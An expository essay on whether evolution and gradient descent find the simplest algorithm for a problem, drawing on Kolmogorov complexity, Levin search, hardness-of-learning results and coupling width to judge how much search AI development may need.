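# Must an optimising process find the simplest algorithm, and what the answer means for how much search is needed

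## What "simplest" means, and why estimates of search depend on it

An optimising process is any procedure that varies candidate solutions to a problem and keeps those that score better. Biological evolution and the training of a neural network are both examples. Forecasters of artificial intelligence have long used what evolution built, and how long it took, to estimate how much work a computer will have to do. Their estimates depend on whether such a process, with limited memory, time and data, ends up at the simplest algorithm for its problem or at a complicated one that happens to work.

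Two opposed inferences depend on the answer. One is that a short algorithm would take only a short search to find. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" which nobody has found yet. Byrnes's existence proof is the human brain, whose design has to fit in the small human genome. With that one design, people invented farming, computers and rockets, none of which had much to do with life on the savannah. Byrnes guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level system. Once the right kind of algorithm does anything impressive, perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of further work would turn it into superintelligence, a system that figures things out much better and faster than people in nearly every domain. Byrnes considers reaching that first impressive stage the hard part, and allows 5 to 25 years for the whole process.

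The other inference is that a brain this complicated must take a long search to find. The evolutionary psychologist Tooby (2023) writes in *The Iron Law Of Intelligence* that evolution has packed the human mind with "immensely powerful tricks, hacks, and heuristics". Paul Allen and Mark Greaves, in an essay that Kling quotes in *The Complexity Brake*, described every structure in the brain as "precisely shaped by millions of years of evolution to do a particular thing". In *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI*, Kokotajlo (2021) has an imaginary sceptic make the inference, pointing out that humans took billions of generations of billions of individuals to appear. Perhaps engineers will have to search as evolution did, over large populations of brain-sized networks. Forecasters have used that idea to produce the evolution anchor, an estimate of the computation needed for human-level AI based on the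 computation that nervous systems did over evolutionary history.

Both inferences depend on nearly the same premise about what optimising processes find. If such a process reliably finds the simplest algorithm that does the job, then a search will find a short algorithm for intelligence, if one exists. But the brain's complexity would then be evidence that none exists, since evolution would have found something simpler if anything simpler worked. If the process instead stops at whatever works, the brain's complexity is poor evidence that the problem is hard, and the existence of a short algorithm is poor evidence that a search will find it soon.

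Kokotajlo thinks the second supposition is true of evolution. A brain ten times larger would use ten times the energy and make birth harder, and a childhood ten times longer would give predators more chances, so evolution favours clever modules and instincts even where a bigger, simpler network would work. Much of the brain's complexity may also serve to direct behaviour towards reproduction without adding to ability. So even if a simple network ten times the brain's size were enough for human-level AI, the brain would look exactly as it does now. Kokotajlo supports this with the example of powered flight, which was achieved at about the time engines matched the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle, when much about how birds fly was still unknown. Kokotajlo calls this single case weak evidence.

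### Candidates, scores and search

A candidate is one possible solution, such as a genome, a program, or a setting of a network's weights. The score is the number the process uses to compare candidates. Search is the work of trying candidates, and researchers measure it either by the number of candidates scored or by the computation used. These two measures can differ greatly, because scoring a candidate may take anywhere from a microsecond to a lifetime.

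In evolution, the candidates are genomes, and the score is fitness, roughly the number of offspring an organism with that genome can expect to leave. Variation comes from copying errors and, in sexual species, the reshuffling of parental genes. Mutations are not directed at improvement, but organisms that suit their surroundings leave more descendants, so their variants spread. Researchers deliberately use the same procedure in directed evolution, mimicking natural selection in the laboratory to develop custom proteins. This work won Frances Arnold, George Smith and Gregory Winter a Nobel Prize in 2018 (Lindau Nobel Laureate Meetings, *How biomimicry leads to new discoveries*).

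Gradient descent is the standard way to train a neural network, which is in effect a very large formula with adjustable numbers in it, the weights. The score here is the loss, a measure of how far the network's outputs fall from the right ones, and lower is better. Calculus gives, for every weight at once, the slope of the loss: how much it would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly. Training then moves each weight a small step downhill,

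$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial \text{loss}}{\partial w},$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step, and repeats this many thousands of times. A mutation tries out one random direction. A gradient covers as many directions as there are weights, which in a large model means billions, though only in the immediate neighbourhood of the current candidate.

### Four measures of simplicity

A program can check whether a number from 0 to 255, written as eight binary digits, is even in more than one way. One is a table with 256 entries, each holding a yes or a no. Another is a one-line rule that answers yes if the last digit is 0. Both give the same answer on every input, so a score that counts right answers cannot separate them, but they differ in what it takes to write them down, build them or run them.

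| Measure | 256-entry table | One-line rule |
|---|---|---|
| Program length | 256 bits of answers, plus the instruction to look them up | one short instruction |
| Circuit size | about 1,000 logic gates, with a separate detector for each even number | 1 gate |
| Running time | one memory read | one test of a digit |
| Network weights | 128 units with 8 input weights each, plus 128 output weights | 1 weight and a threshold |

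Program length is the number of bits needed to write an algorithm down in a fixed language. Circuit size counts logic gates, and running time counts steps. For a neural network, "small" can mean few nonzero weights or weights of small magnitude. Weight decay is a training rule that steadily reduces the magnitude of the weights.

The Kolmogorov complexity of an output or function is the length of the shortest program that produces or computes it. This can be low even when the output looks complicated. Silva (2026), in *The program is still there*, gives the example of Rule 30, a fixed local rule for updating a row of black and white cells. The successive colours of the centre cell look random, but a 74.5-bit program prints the first 500. No general procedure can certify that a program is the shortest possible, so the length of any program we find is only an upper limit on the complexity.

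For most purposes a short program is good enough, even if it isn't the shortest. A program shorter than the data it reproduces cannot be a stored copy of them. Silva reasons that if it also predicts terms outside those data, it has captured something of the process that produced them. The even-number task is a small example. A table filled in from 200 known answers still has 56 blanks, and the rule fills them all.

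Evenness is an easy case because the rule does at least as well as any alternative on every measure. Often, an algorithm that is simple by one measure is not simple by another. A chess program that works through every possible continuation plays perfectly and fits on a page, but it would never finish its first move. AIXI, a formal definition of an ideally intelligent agent, can be written in a few lines of mathematics, but no computer can run it. Hutter, who invented AIXI, raises the concern in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that useful intelligence may be complicated, and that reaching it from a short algorithm may take too long.

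A resource limit is a bound on memory, running time, data or energy, placed either on the search or on the solution it finds. Different limits can favour different solutions. Scarce memory counts against a lookup table, but scarce time can favour one, because recalling an answer can be faster than computing it, as with memorised multiplication tables. A process has a simplicity bias if it reaches simple functions more often than complex ones that fit the data equally well, whether or not anybody imposed a limit.

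### What a system computes, how it does so, and what produced it

A system's function is what it computes, and its implementation is the mechanism that computes it. Either can be simple while the other is not. Byrnes (2020), in *Building brain-inspired AGI is infinitely easier than understanding the brain*, uses the example of a nerve circuit in the crustacean stomach. The circuit has about thirty neurons, and researchers have mapped all the connections, but decades of work have not fully explained how it operates. It produces a steady rhythm, which a programmer could write in one line of Python. Byrnes took the example from a popular history of neuroscience without checking the original papers, but the distinction holds even if the example is inaccurate.

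A mechanism with few parts can also be complicated. In 1996 the engineer Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit of 37 logic gates that did a job seemingly beyond those components. It exploited stray electrical coupling and behaved differently on nominally identical chips. The circuit was small, but a full explanation of why it worked would have had to include the physics of one particular chip.

In machine learning, "the algorithm" can mean the learning procedure that people write or the trained model that the procedure produces from data. The procedure may be simple even when the model is not. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, has 175 billion weights, but a programmer can write the procedure that adjusts such weights in a few pages of code. There are also two searches to estimate, the one people carry out to find a learning algorithm and the one the algorithm carries out during training.

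Michael Nielsen's *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, an appendix to the online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, shows how much the two descriptions can differ in length. An adult brain has about 100 trillion connections, and a coarse description of them would take some 70 quadrillion bits. Human and chimpanzee DNA differ at about 125 million base pairs, or 250 million bits. Nielsen supposes, for the sake of argument, that half of those bits concern the brain. That leaves 125 million bits, or about 25 million words of English, which is roughly half a billion times less than the wiring would take. The genome therefore cannot list the connections and can only specify an architecture and some principles by which the rest develops. The figure leaves out whatever intelligence humans share with chimpanzees, and Nielsen is only guessing that the interesting principles lie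 in the difference.

Nielsen leans towards the view that there is a simple algorithm for intelligence, mainly because optimists try more things. Nielsen cites an experiment in which Mriganka Sur's team rerouted the signals from newborn ferrets' eyes to the brain region that normally handles hearing. That region developed maps of visual orientation, though rougher than the usual ones, and the animals could respond to flashes of light. This suggests a common way of learning across the brain, although the tests measured only very crude vision. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, disagreed. He pointed to hundreds of brain regions with different architectures and concluded, "The trick is that there is no trick." Nielsen replies that different regions could still grow out of shared principles, but doubts that anyone will ever find a really short algorithm, meaning one of up to a thousand lines.

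Both camps may be right about different parts of the brain. In Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Adam Marblestone describes Byrnes's theory that the brain combines a fairly uniform learner, chiefly the cortex, with a mostly fixed "steering" system in the hypothalamus and brainstem that supplies rewards and instincts. A 2023 mouse study by Fei Chen and colleagues found a disproportionate share of the brain's distinct cell types in the steering regions, which fits this division. Marblestone grants that the theory's details are far from validated. If it is broadly right, the brain would have many of Tooby's tricks and hacks, but a builder of learning machines could leave many of them out.

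### The naive estimate

The crudest way to estimate the amount of search from simplicity is to assume a blind search, in which one candidate's score doesn't help choose the next. There are $2^L$ strings of $L$ bits, so finding one particular program takes up to $2^L$ tries, and about half as many on average. There are about a million candidates at 20 bits and about a trillion at 40. If $M$ of the strings would work, the typical number of tries falls to roughly $2^L/M$. Each try also takes time to run, so the total time for Levin search, a method that gives shorter programs a larger share of computing time, is $2^L$ multiplied by the program's running time.

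The same arithmetic, run backwards, measures what a process has achieved. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky proposed calculating what fraction of all possible outcomes are at least as good as the one reached. A one-in-a-million result then counts as 19.9 bits. *How to measure optimisation power* objects that it is unclear what should count as a random try. Random keystrokes almost never make a working program, while random choices from a menu of valid instructions often do, so the number of bits depends on the language the search uses.

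The naive sum gives absurd answers for real cases. The Rule 30 program, at 74.5 bits, would require up to 27 billion trillion candidates, yet Silva's search engine recovered a program for that sequence. A thousand lines of code, at a low estimate of ten bits a line, comes to 10,000 bits, and $2^{10{,}000}$ has 3,011 digits. So the first inference cannot rest on shortness alone, because an algorithm could be short enough to print in a pamphlet and still be far out of reach of blind search. Nielsen's 125 million bits would give a number with nearly 38 million digits. Evolution produced the human brain anyway, so either an enormous share of the possible genomes would have done as well, or the search was far from blind.

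A related difficulty arises in a 2024 attempt by Iris van Rooij and co-authors to prove that learning human-like intelligence is intractable. They argued that no feasible procedure can take samples of human behaviour and find an algorithm of bounded length that predicts the behaviour better than chance. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found that the proof requires the learner to cope with any data a fast program could generate, including data scrambled by a cipher, whereas human behaviour is one highly structured source. The same reasoning would wrongly imply that nobody could train a network to sort photographs, or even to tell bright images from dark ones. Guerzhoy argues only that a limit on the algorithm's length does not settle whether learning human behaviour is tractable without facts about the data and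 the learner's built-in biases.

How far the number of tries in a real search falls below $2^L$ depends largely on whether the score rewards partial progress. A 40-bit combination lock that opens only when every bit is right may take a trillion tries. If the lock clicked each time one more bit was right, someone could open it in about 40. Silva uses "coupling width" to mean the largest number of parts of a program that must change together before the score moves. It is 40 for the silent lock and 1 for the clicking one, although the combination is equally long in both. The following sections use proofs, recorded searches, experiments and forecasts to test whether $2^L$ or some much smaller number is the right estimate for evolution and for gradient descent.

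## What can be proved about whether the simplest program is found

Blind search is slow, but with unlimited time it finds the shortest program that prints a given set of data. One way is to run every program in the language in turn, a few steps at a time, adding longer programs as time goes on. Whenever a program halts after printing exactly the right data, the searcher keeps it if it is shorter than the best one found so far. The shortest program halts after a finite number of steps, so the search eventually finds it and never replaces it. In general, though, there is no way to tell when this has happened.

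### Why nobody can certify the shortest program

The difficulty is that some shorter programs are still running, and any of them might eventually print the data. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can decide whether a program will halt.

A short argument by contradiction shows that no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string of bits. Suppose such a program existed and was 10,000 bits long. A second program could use it to go through all strings in order and print the first one whose complexity exceeded a million. Besides the first program's 10,000 bits, the second needs only a short loop and the number one million, which takes 20 bits to write. So a program of perhaps 11,000 bits would print a string that no program of a million bits or fewer can print. This is a contradiction, so the first program cannot exist.

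No process that always halts can find the shortest program in every case, because the length of that program is the Kolmogorov complexity, which is uncomputable.

In the 1970s Gregory Chaitin applied the argument to mathematical proof. He considered a formal system (a set of axioms and rules) that proves only true statements. A program can list the system's proofs one by one until it finds a proof that a particular string has complexity above a million, and then print that string. If the axioms, the rules and the loop fit into 11,000 bits, the same contradiction follows, so the system contains no such proof for any string. Yet nearly all long strings have complexity above a million. Of the strings 1,000,020 bits long, fewer than one in 500,000 has a program of a million bits or less, because there are too few programs that short.

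Despite both results, it is still possible to prove a very short program minimal by checking all the shorter ones. Finding the shortest program also becomes computable when every program must finish within $t$ steps, because a searcher can run each one for $t$ steps, discard those that have not finished, and take the shortest that succeeds. Organisms and deployed networks always face some deadline, so the shortest program that is fast enough for them can in principle be found, though only by a blind search.

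### Levin search trades length against time

Leonid Levin's 1973 search method needs no time limit set in advance. In round $k$ it runs every program of length $\ell \le k$ for $2^{k-\ell}$ steps and checks whether the output solves the problem. If no program succeeds, round $k+1$ doubles every program's step limit and adds programs one bit longer. Under the usual convention that no valid program is the beginning of another, the step limits in round $k$ add up to at most $2^k$.

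A program of length $\ell$ that needs $t$ steps finishes in the first round where $2^{k-\ell} \ge t$, which means

$$k \ge \ell + \log_2 t.$$

The winning program therefore has the lowest sum of length and log running time, up to rounding. Silva calls this sum by its standard name, Kt. One extra bit of length adds as much to it as one doubling of the running time.

Suppose two programs solve a problem. One is 100 bits long and runs for $2^{40}$ steps, about a trillion, and the other is 130 bits long and runs for 32 steps. Adding each program's length to the base-2 logarithm of its running time gives totals of 140 and 135, so Levin search finds the longer program first. In round 135, the longer program gets its 32 steps and finishes, while the shorter one gets only 1/32 of the steps it needs. If the search continued, it would find the shorter program in round 140, after about 32 times as much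 work. No computer could perform $2^{135}$ steps, so the example illustrates only the order in which the search would find the programs.

Resource limits decide between the same two programs. If program storage is limited to 110 bits, only the 100-bit program fits, and if the answer is needed within a billion steps, only the 130-bit program finishes in time. Storage limits therefore favour short programs, while time limits favour longer, faster ones. Working memory is a separate matter, since a short program may use a lot of it while running. Large language models have room for billions of weights but do roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each word fragment they produce, so their limit on length is loose and their limit on time is fairly tight. If this reasoning is right, training should favour long, fast solutions in these models.

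Levin search is also, in a limited sense, the best possible method. For a family of problems, such as factoring ever larger numbers, its running time is at most a constant multiple of the best program's, plus a term proportional to the size of the input. However, the constant is roughly $2^\ell$, where $\ell$ is the length of that best program, so the running time can still grow exponentially with program length, as it does in blind search.

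Some problems have no fastest program. Manuel Blum proved in 1967 that, for any computable speed-up, there is a problem where, for every program that solves it, another is faster by that margin on all but finitely many inputs. For example, if one program takes $T$ steps, another might take only $\log_2 T$, a third only the logarithm of that, and so on. A comment on Cole Wyeth's 2025 essay *Glass box learners want to be black box* sketches the construction. On input $N$, the task is to simulate the first $N$ programs in a list, running the early ones for vastly more steps than the later ones. A program that stores the results of the first few simulations skips the longest ones, and one that stores more results skips more.

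Blum's theorem concerns the speed of programs, not their length. Every solvable problem has a shortest program, because lengths are whole numbers and cannot decrease forever. Only finitely many programs are shorter than any given length, so an endless series of ever faster programs must include longer and longer ones.

### A solution need not be the simplest to generalise

Anselm Blumer and three co-authors proved in 1987 how much data it takes before a program that fits the examples can be trusted on new ones. Call a program bad if it errs on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of cases. A bad program gets $m$ random examples all right with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^m$, which is less than $e^{-\varepsilon m}$. There are at most $2^L$ programs of $L$ bits, so the chance that any bad one among them fits all the examples is below $2^L e^{-\varepsilon m}$. Setting this equal to a tolerated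 risk $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives the number of examples that is sure to be enough:

$$m = \frac{L \ln 2 + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

With an error rate of 5% and a 1% risk of being misled, a 100-bit program needs about 1,480 examples and a 1,000-bit program about 13,960. Each extra bit requires about 14 more examples. The 130-bit program from the Levin example would need about 420 more examples than the 100-bit program, but it runs 34 billion times faster.

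The derivation doesn't require the program to be the shortest that fits, and it doesn't depend on how the program was found. If the simplest rule takes 100 bits and evolution or training finds a clumsy version ten times as long, the clumsy version will still be right on at least 95% of new cases, at the same confidence, provided there were enough examples. Scarce data does favour short programs, because with only 1,480 examples the guarantee covers only programs of up to 100 bits, but the guarantee is the same for every program within that limit.

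The guarantee holds only if the examples are random draws from the same source as the later cases and the language is fixed before anyone looks at the data. The formula gives a sufficient number of examples, but fewer may be enough. A network with a million 32-bit weights takes 32 million bits to write out in full, so the formula gives a figure of about 440 million examples. In practice, image classifiers with about a million weights do well after training on 50,000 pictures. Either such networks could be written in far fewer bits than they take to store, or they generalise for a reason this argument doesn't cover. Experiments and a theorem on the size of weights bear on the first possibility.

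### How hard it is to find short, fast programs

A searcher can find the shortest program that prints a string $x$ within a time limit $t$ by trying them all. The length of that program is written $K^t(x)$, where $t$ is a polynomial in the length of $x$. Whether there is a much quicker way to find it is a question about cryptography, and in particular about one-way functions, which a computer can evaluate quickly but cannot feasibly run backwards. Multiplying two large primes is the standard candidate, since recovering the primes seems to be very slow. Liu and Pass (2020), in *On One-way Functions and Kolmogorov Complexity*, proved that one-way functions exist if and only if $K^t$ is "mildly" hard to compute on average.

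One direction of the link is fairly intuitive. If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom generators, which stretch a short random seed into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from a random one. The long string has a short, fast program, consisting of the generator and the seed, whereas a truly random string almost never has one. A quick way of measuring $K^t$ would therefore distinguish the two and break the generator. The full proof needs a further argument, because the generator's outputs may be a tiny fraction of all strings.

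"Mildly" hard means that every fast algorithm gets at least a small share of strings wrong, perhaps one in a million for strings of 1,000 bits. Most strings are random and have no short program to find, so a high success rate over all strings is weak evidence of success on the ones with structure. For targets with structure, Silva shows that if one-way functions exist, there is a family of targets, each with a short, fast program, for which any polynomial-time method almost always fails to find such a program.

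*Hardness Conjectures as Information Constraints* (2026) points out that this obstacle differs from Chaitin's, since it concerns description length under a time limit, while Chaitin's concerns certifying randomness with no such limit. It also depends on the unproved assumption that one-way functions exist. Proving that they do would settle the P versus NP question, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

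A learner usually has inputs as well as answers, and wants a program that computes the answers from the inputs. Liu and Pass (2021), in *On One-way Functions from NP-Complete Problems*, studied the similar problem of finding the shortest fast program that prints $x$ when given auxiliary data $z$. They showed that this problem is NP-complete, so a fast method for every case would give fast methods for every problem in NP, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked quickly. They also showed that it is again hard on average if and only if one-way functions exist.

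Hirahara (2022), in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP*, proved that learning efficient programs is NP-hard, a question open since about 1990. The proof uses randomised reductions, which translate one problem into another and may make random choices in doing so. Hirahara proved in the same sense that it is NP-hard to find the smallest circuit that agrees with a table of answers when some entries are blank. The even-number table with 56 blanks is a very easy instance of that task.

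It is unclear how much this NP-hardness matters to evolution or to training. It means only that some instances are hard, and these may look nothing like the problems an animal faces. More importantly, the Occam bound shows that a learner doesn't need the shortest program, so the relevant question is whether a *fairly* short one is hard to find. Hirahara's theorem covers some approximation, and comes what the paper calls "somewhat close" to covering improper learning, in which the learner may return anything that predicts well. But it does not cover improper learning, which is what evolution and gradient descent do. Hirahara and Nanashima, in *A Sharp Characterization of Pessiland*, studied average-case approximation in agnostic learning, where no program need fit the data perfectly. They proved that even a rough estimate of the minimum program length is hard to get if and only if NP is hard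 on average. How rough the estimate is depends on a parameter of the data source.

If P equalled NP, the search would be easy, but we might still not understand what it found. Lance Fortnow writes in *Complexity and Explainable AI* (2023), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, that we could then find the smallest possible circuit for the travelling salesman problem and still have no idea why it worked. Ryan Williams replied that we could also find the shortest formal proof that the circuit was correct, although a human might not follow the proof either.

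### What survived October 2026

Complexity theorists often assumed more than P ≠ NP, and one of their favourite assumptions, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, has turned out to be false. Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced it in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the task of deciding whether some setting of $n$ true-or-false variables satisfies a list of conditions, each offering three alternatives. The hypothesis held that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps for some fixed $c > 0$, so the running time must grow exponentially with the number of variables.

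In October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the exponential time hypothesis. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than any fixed multiple of $n$. An internal research model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. OpenAI's algorithm takes about $2^{O(n \log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ steps, as Fortnow explains in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026). A stronger form of the hypothesis, which concerns conditions with more alternatives, is also false.

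The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not affect the theorems on finding short programs, because neither Liu and Pass nor Hirahara assumed the hypothesis. Liu and Pass proved an equivalence, which holds whether or not one-way functions exist. The refutation also does not affect newer results that rest on other assumptions. In *Non-Levin NP-Hardness of Implicit MCSP and PAC Learning under Few Assumptions*, Goldberg, Juvekar and Kabanets (2026) derive the NP-hardness of related learning problems from one assumption about cryptography and one about the length of logical proofs. P versus NP remains open. Fortnow stresses that the new algorithm does not speed up every problem in NP. For example, translating the travelling-salesman problem into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears.

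The results affected are those that quantify how hard a problem is. Any proof that relied on the hypothesis to show that a problem takes exponential time no longer holds, although Fortnow notes that its conclusion may still be true. Gasarch suggests a weaker replacement in Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), namely that for some $c$ between 0 and 1 no algorithm solves 3-SAT in $2^{n^c}$ steps.

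The refutation changes nothing in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, using OpenAI's own parameters, that even the better of the algorithm's two versions is an exhaustive search on any input with fewer than $2^{131071}$ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Fortnow predicts in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that no version will ever beat the methods that working SAT solvers already use.

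The episode weakens the kind of evidence that comes from many people trying to do better and failing. Gasarch had written two years earlier that this was the main reason to believe the hypothesis, and that it was "not mathematical evidence". Much of the case for one-way functions rests on the same kind of evidence. The claim that no fast method finds short programs is still a good bet, but somewhat less certain than it looked in September 2026.

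### A powerful predictor cannot be simple

The results so far concern finding a short program for one problem. A short algorithm for intelligence would have to solve many problems, and Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved a limit on its ability to do so. Legg defines a predictor as a program that reads the first $n$ bits of a sequence and predicts the next, with unlimited time, memory and data. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

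For every predictor, there is a sequence on which all its predictions are wrong. Each bit of this sequence is the opposite of what the predictor predicts from the earlier bits. A program can generate the sequence using a copy of the predictor and a few extra instructions, so the sequence can be only slightly more complex than the predictor. If a predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$, the sequence it always gets wrong must have complexity above $n$, so the predictor's own complexity is at least $n$, minus a small constant.

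That limit is nearly exact. Legg describes a predictor of about $n + 2\log_2 n$ bits that learns every sequence of complexity up to $n$. It runs all programs of up to $n$ bits in parallel and predicts the next output of the first one that matches the data so far. To determine when to stop waiting for programs that have stopped printing, it stores the number of programs that print forever. That number takes up almost all of the predictor's length.

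Randomising does not help the predictor, because the opposing sequence can always take the bit to which the predictor assigns the lower probability. Limits on time or memory don't change the result either, since flipping a bit takes almost no time or memory. A version of Chaitin's argument also applies. If a formal system could prove that a particular program learns to predict every sequence up to a very high complexity, a short search through the proofs would find that program. The search would then be a short description of a program that cannot have one.

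The theorem applies to predictors that must learn *every* sequence up to some complexity, which is a severe requirement. A predictor that always guesses 0 learns any sequence that eventually becomes all zeros, even one that begins with a million random bits. A slightly longer predictor learns every repeating pattern, whatever its complexity. Legg also proves that some individual sequences defeat all simple predictors, but the theorem doesn't show that these sequences occur in nature. A short algorithm could fail on all the sequences built to defeat it and still learn physics, language and chess.

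Wyeth's essay uses Legg's theorem to argue for a position between the two views of intelligence. Wyeth thinks it should be possible to write a fairly short algorithm for intelligence, a simple "kernel", but that this algorithm would learn and modify itself until it looked like noise. One reason is that neural networks have simple training procedures but complicated trained models. Another is that a perfectly compressed object has no pattern left for an observer to find. Wyeth also takes Blum's theorem as a sign that methods may keep improving forever without reaching a best one, and calls the whole essay "intuitive speculation with scattered mathematical justification".

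Legg's theorem supports this less directly than it seems to. Legg measures the whole predictor, including its ability to learn, and treats everything it has read as input. By that measure, a short learning algorithm is still short after reading a trillion words, and it will still fail to predict some simple sequences. Wyeth responds by measuring the model after training, when the weights are part of the program that processes each new text and make that program very long. This is reasonable, but the extra length comes from the training data, not the learning algorithm.

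One commenter on the essay objects that Blum's theorem is poor evidence about where learning leads. The theorem guarantees that faster programs exist, but their speed comes from tables of facts about which programs never halt, and no procedure can work out such facts in general. A process that has to find its solutions may therefore never reach these programs. Another commenter thinks the structure of a learned program could stay legible if people built it in a suitable formalism, for instance as a sparse network assembled from small programs, though its behaviour might still be hard to foresee.

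A third commenter reaches Wyeth's conclusion more simply by asking whether the source code of an intelligent system would contain the fact that tyres are usually black. If so, it would also have to contain countless other facts, which would make it extremely complicated. If not, it would have to define an algorithm that learns such facts. That algorithm could be short and legible, but the trained system would still be complicated because the world is. On this account, a complicated adult brain isn't evidence against the simple core that Byrnes expects, but it doesn't help to find that core either.

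## What can be proved about the cost of the search

The $2^L$ tries of a blind search are an upper bound on the number needed to find an $L$-bit program. Theorems about search by score show how many fewer tries can be enough, and which features of a problem determine this.

These theorems treat the problem as a black box. An algorithm proposes a candidate, reads its score, and uses all the scores so far to choose the next candidate. *Complexity Theory for Discrete Black-Box Optimization Heuristics* (Doerr, 2018) surveys the results. The usual measure of how much search is needed is the average number of candidates an algorithm scores before finding the best one, on the hardest problem in some class. The measure uses a class because, for any single problem, some algorithm proposes the best candidate on its first try.

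If a score can take only $v$ different values, each try yields at most $\log_2 v$ bits of information. Finding 30 unknown bits from right-or-wrong answers therefore takes at least 29 tries. This bound is far below the number actually needed, because nearly every answer is "wrong", and an answer the searcher could have foreseen gives almost no information. Droste, Jansen and Wegener proved that finding a single hidden solution among $n$-bit strings takes $2^{n-1} + 0.5$ tries on average, a result cited in *Choosing the Right Algorithm With Hints From Complexity Theory* (2021). For 30 bits that is about 537 million tries, and no evolutionary algorithm or hill-climber can do better.

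A search can use few tries and still require a lot of computation. Suppose the task is to find the largest group of mutual acquaintances among 100 people. Doerr describes a method that uses one try to ask about each of the 4,950 pairs, works out the answer offline, and submits it as try number 4,951. The count of tries leaves out the offline step, which may take exponential time.

### Coupling width

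Silva treats a candidate program as a fixed frame with open fields, such as which operation to use or which register (storage slot) to read. Each field takes one of $d$ values, and the search starts from a baseline setting that scores poorly. A set of fields is coupled if changing only some of them never alters the score, but some change to all of them at once raises it. The coupling width $\kappa$ is the size of the largest coupled set. For the silent 40-bit lock, $d$ is 3 if the dials start at a blank position.

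The lower bound comes from imagining an opponent who answers the queries without having decided in advance which settings are improvements. Any query that leaves at least one coupled field at its baseline value gets the baseline score, so it reveals nothing. The $m$ improvements are among the $(d-1)^\kappa$ settings in which every coupled field has changed. The opponent can keep giving the baseline score until only $m$ of these settings remain untested, so an algorithm that makes no random choices may have to score $(d-1)^\kappa - m + 1$ of them to find one improvement.

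An algorithm that makes random choices is harder to trap, because the opponent cannot foresee its queries. But such an algorithm amounts to a random pick from a collection of predictable ones. If the improvements are placed at random, it cannot do better on average than the best predictable algorithm. This argument, known as Yao's principle, gives a lower bound of

$$\text{a constant} \times \frac{(d-1)^\kappa}{m}$$

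tries in the worst case. With eight registers to choose from, ten coupled fields give $7^{10}$ settings, or about 282 million. With a catalogue of 53 operations, five coupled slots give about 418 million.

The bound needs no unproved assumption, unlike the results that depend on one-way functions. It is a worst case over all the scores that have a given coupling width, so a particular problem may be much easier. A small width doesn't guarantee an easy search either. At a local optimum, where no change to any set of fields improves the score, Silva sets $\kappa$ to zero and the bound gives no information. In a "trap" problem, partial progress raises the score but leads away from the solution. Droste, Jansen and Wegener showed that a trap with a hidden optimum takes as many tries to solve as a single hidden solution with no clues.

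### Thirty unknown fields at four widths

Silva constructed a family of programs to separate the effect of coupling width from that of the number of unknowns. Each program has $k$ unknown fields, and each field points either to a register holding 0 or to one holding 1. The program starts with the number 1. For each field in turn, it doubles the number and subtracts the contents of that field's register. After every $\kappa$ fields, it outputs the current number.

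If three fields point to 1, 0 and 1, the successive values are 1, 2 and 3. With $\kappa = 1$ the program outputs all three, and with $\kappa = 3$ it outputs only the last. An output matches the target only when every field up to that point is right. The score is therefore the number of consecutive correct blocks of $\kappa$ fields, counted from the start.

A block has $2^\kappa$ possible settings, so a searcher who goes through them in any order makes $(2^\kappa - 1)/2$ wrong guesses on average. There are $k/\kappa$ blocks, and the final, fully correct try adds one:

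$$\text{expected tries} = 1 + \frac{k}{\kappa}\cdot\frac{2^\kappa - 1}{2}.$$

Silva proves that no method that reads only the score has a lower average when the target is random. For 30 unknown fields the formula gives these figures:

| Coupling width $\kappa$ | Blocks | Expected tries |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 16 |
| 5 | 6 | 94 |
| 10 | 3 | about 1,536 |
| 30 | 1 | about 537 million |

The number of unknown fields is the same in every row, and the fixed part of the program differs only in how often it outputs a value. Even so, the last search takes over 30 million times as many tries as the first. Knowing that an algorithm has 30 unknown bits is therefore very little help in predicting how long it will take to find.

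These figures are minimums for a searcher that remembers every result and never repeats a mistake. Simulated evolution needs many more evaluations. In *Optimizing Epochal Evolutionary Search*, van Nimwegen and Crutchfield (1998) ran a genetic algorithm, with mutation and selection but no mixing of parents, on the same kind of score, which they called the royal staircase. With 8 blocks of 8 bits, it needed about 500,000 evaluations on average, about 490 times the 1,021 given by the formula. Blind search over 64 bits would need about nine billion billion evaluations.

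Mutation causes part of the waste, because a rate high enough to try many new settings also breaks finished blocks. Improved strings often disappeared before they could spread. The members of a population were also closely related, so they tended to be wrong in similar ways. Runs with identical settings varied so much that the standard deviation was nearly as large as the average.

Block size still mattered more than total length. The algorithm needed about 50,000 evaluations for a string of 6 blocks of 6 bits and about 200,000 for one of 4 blocks of 10 bits, though the second string is only four bits longer.

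### Structure replaces search at most bit for bit

Someone who already knows something about the answer can rewrite the problem so that fewer fields are coupled. Silva measures the structure added in this way by the Kolmogorov complexity of the rewriting, meaning the rules that translate between the old problem and the new one. The conservation law states that each bit of structure removes at most one bit of search, so it can at most halve the number of tries:

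$$K(\text{structure}) + \log_2(\text{tries}) \;\ge\; \kappa\log_2(d-1) - \text{a logarithmic term}.$$

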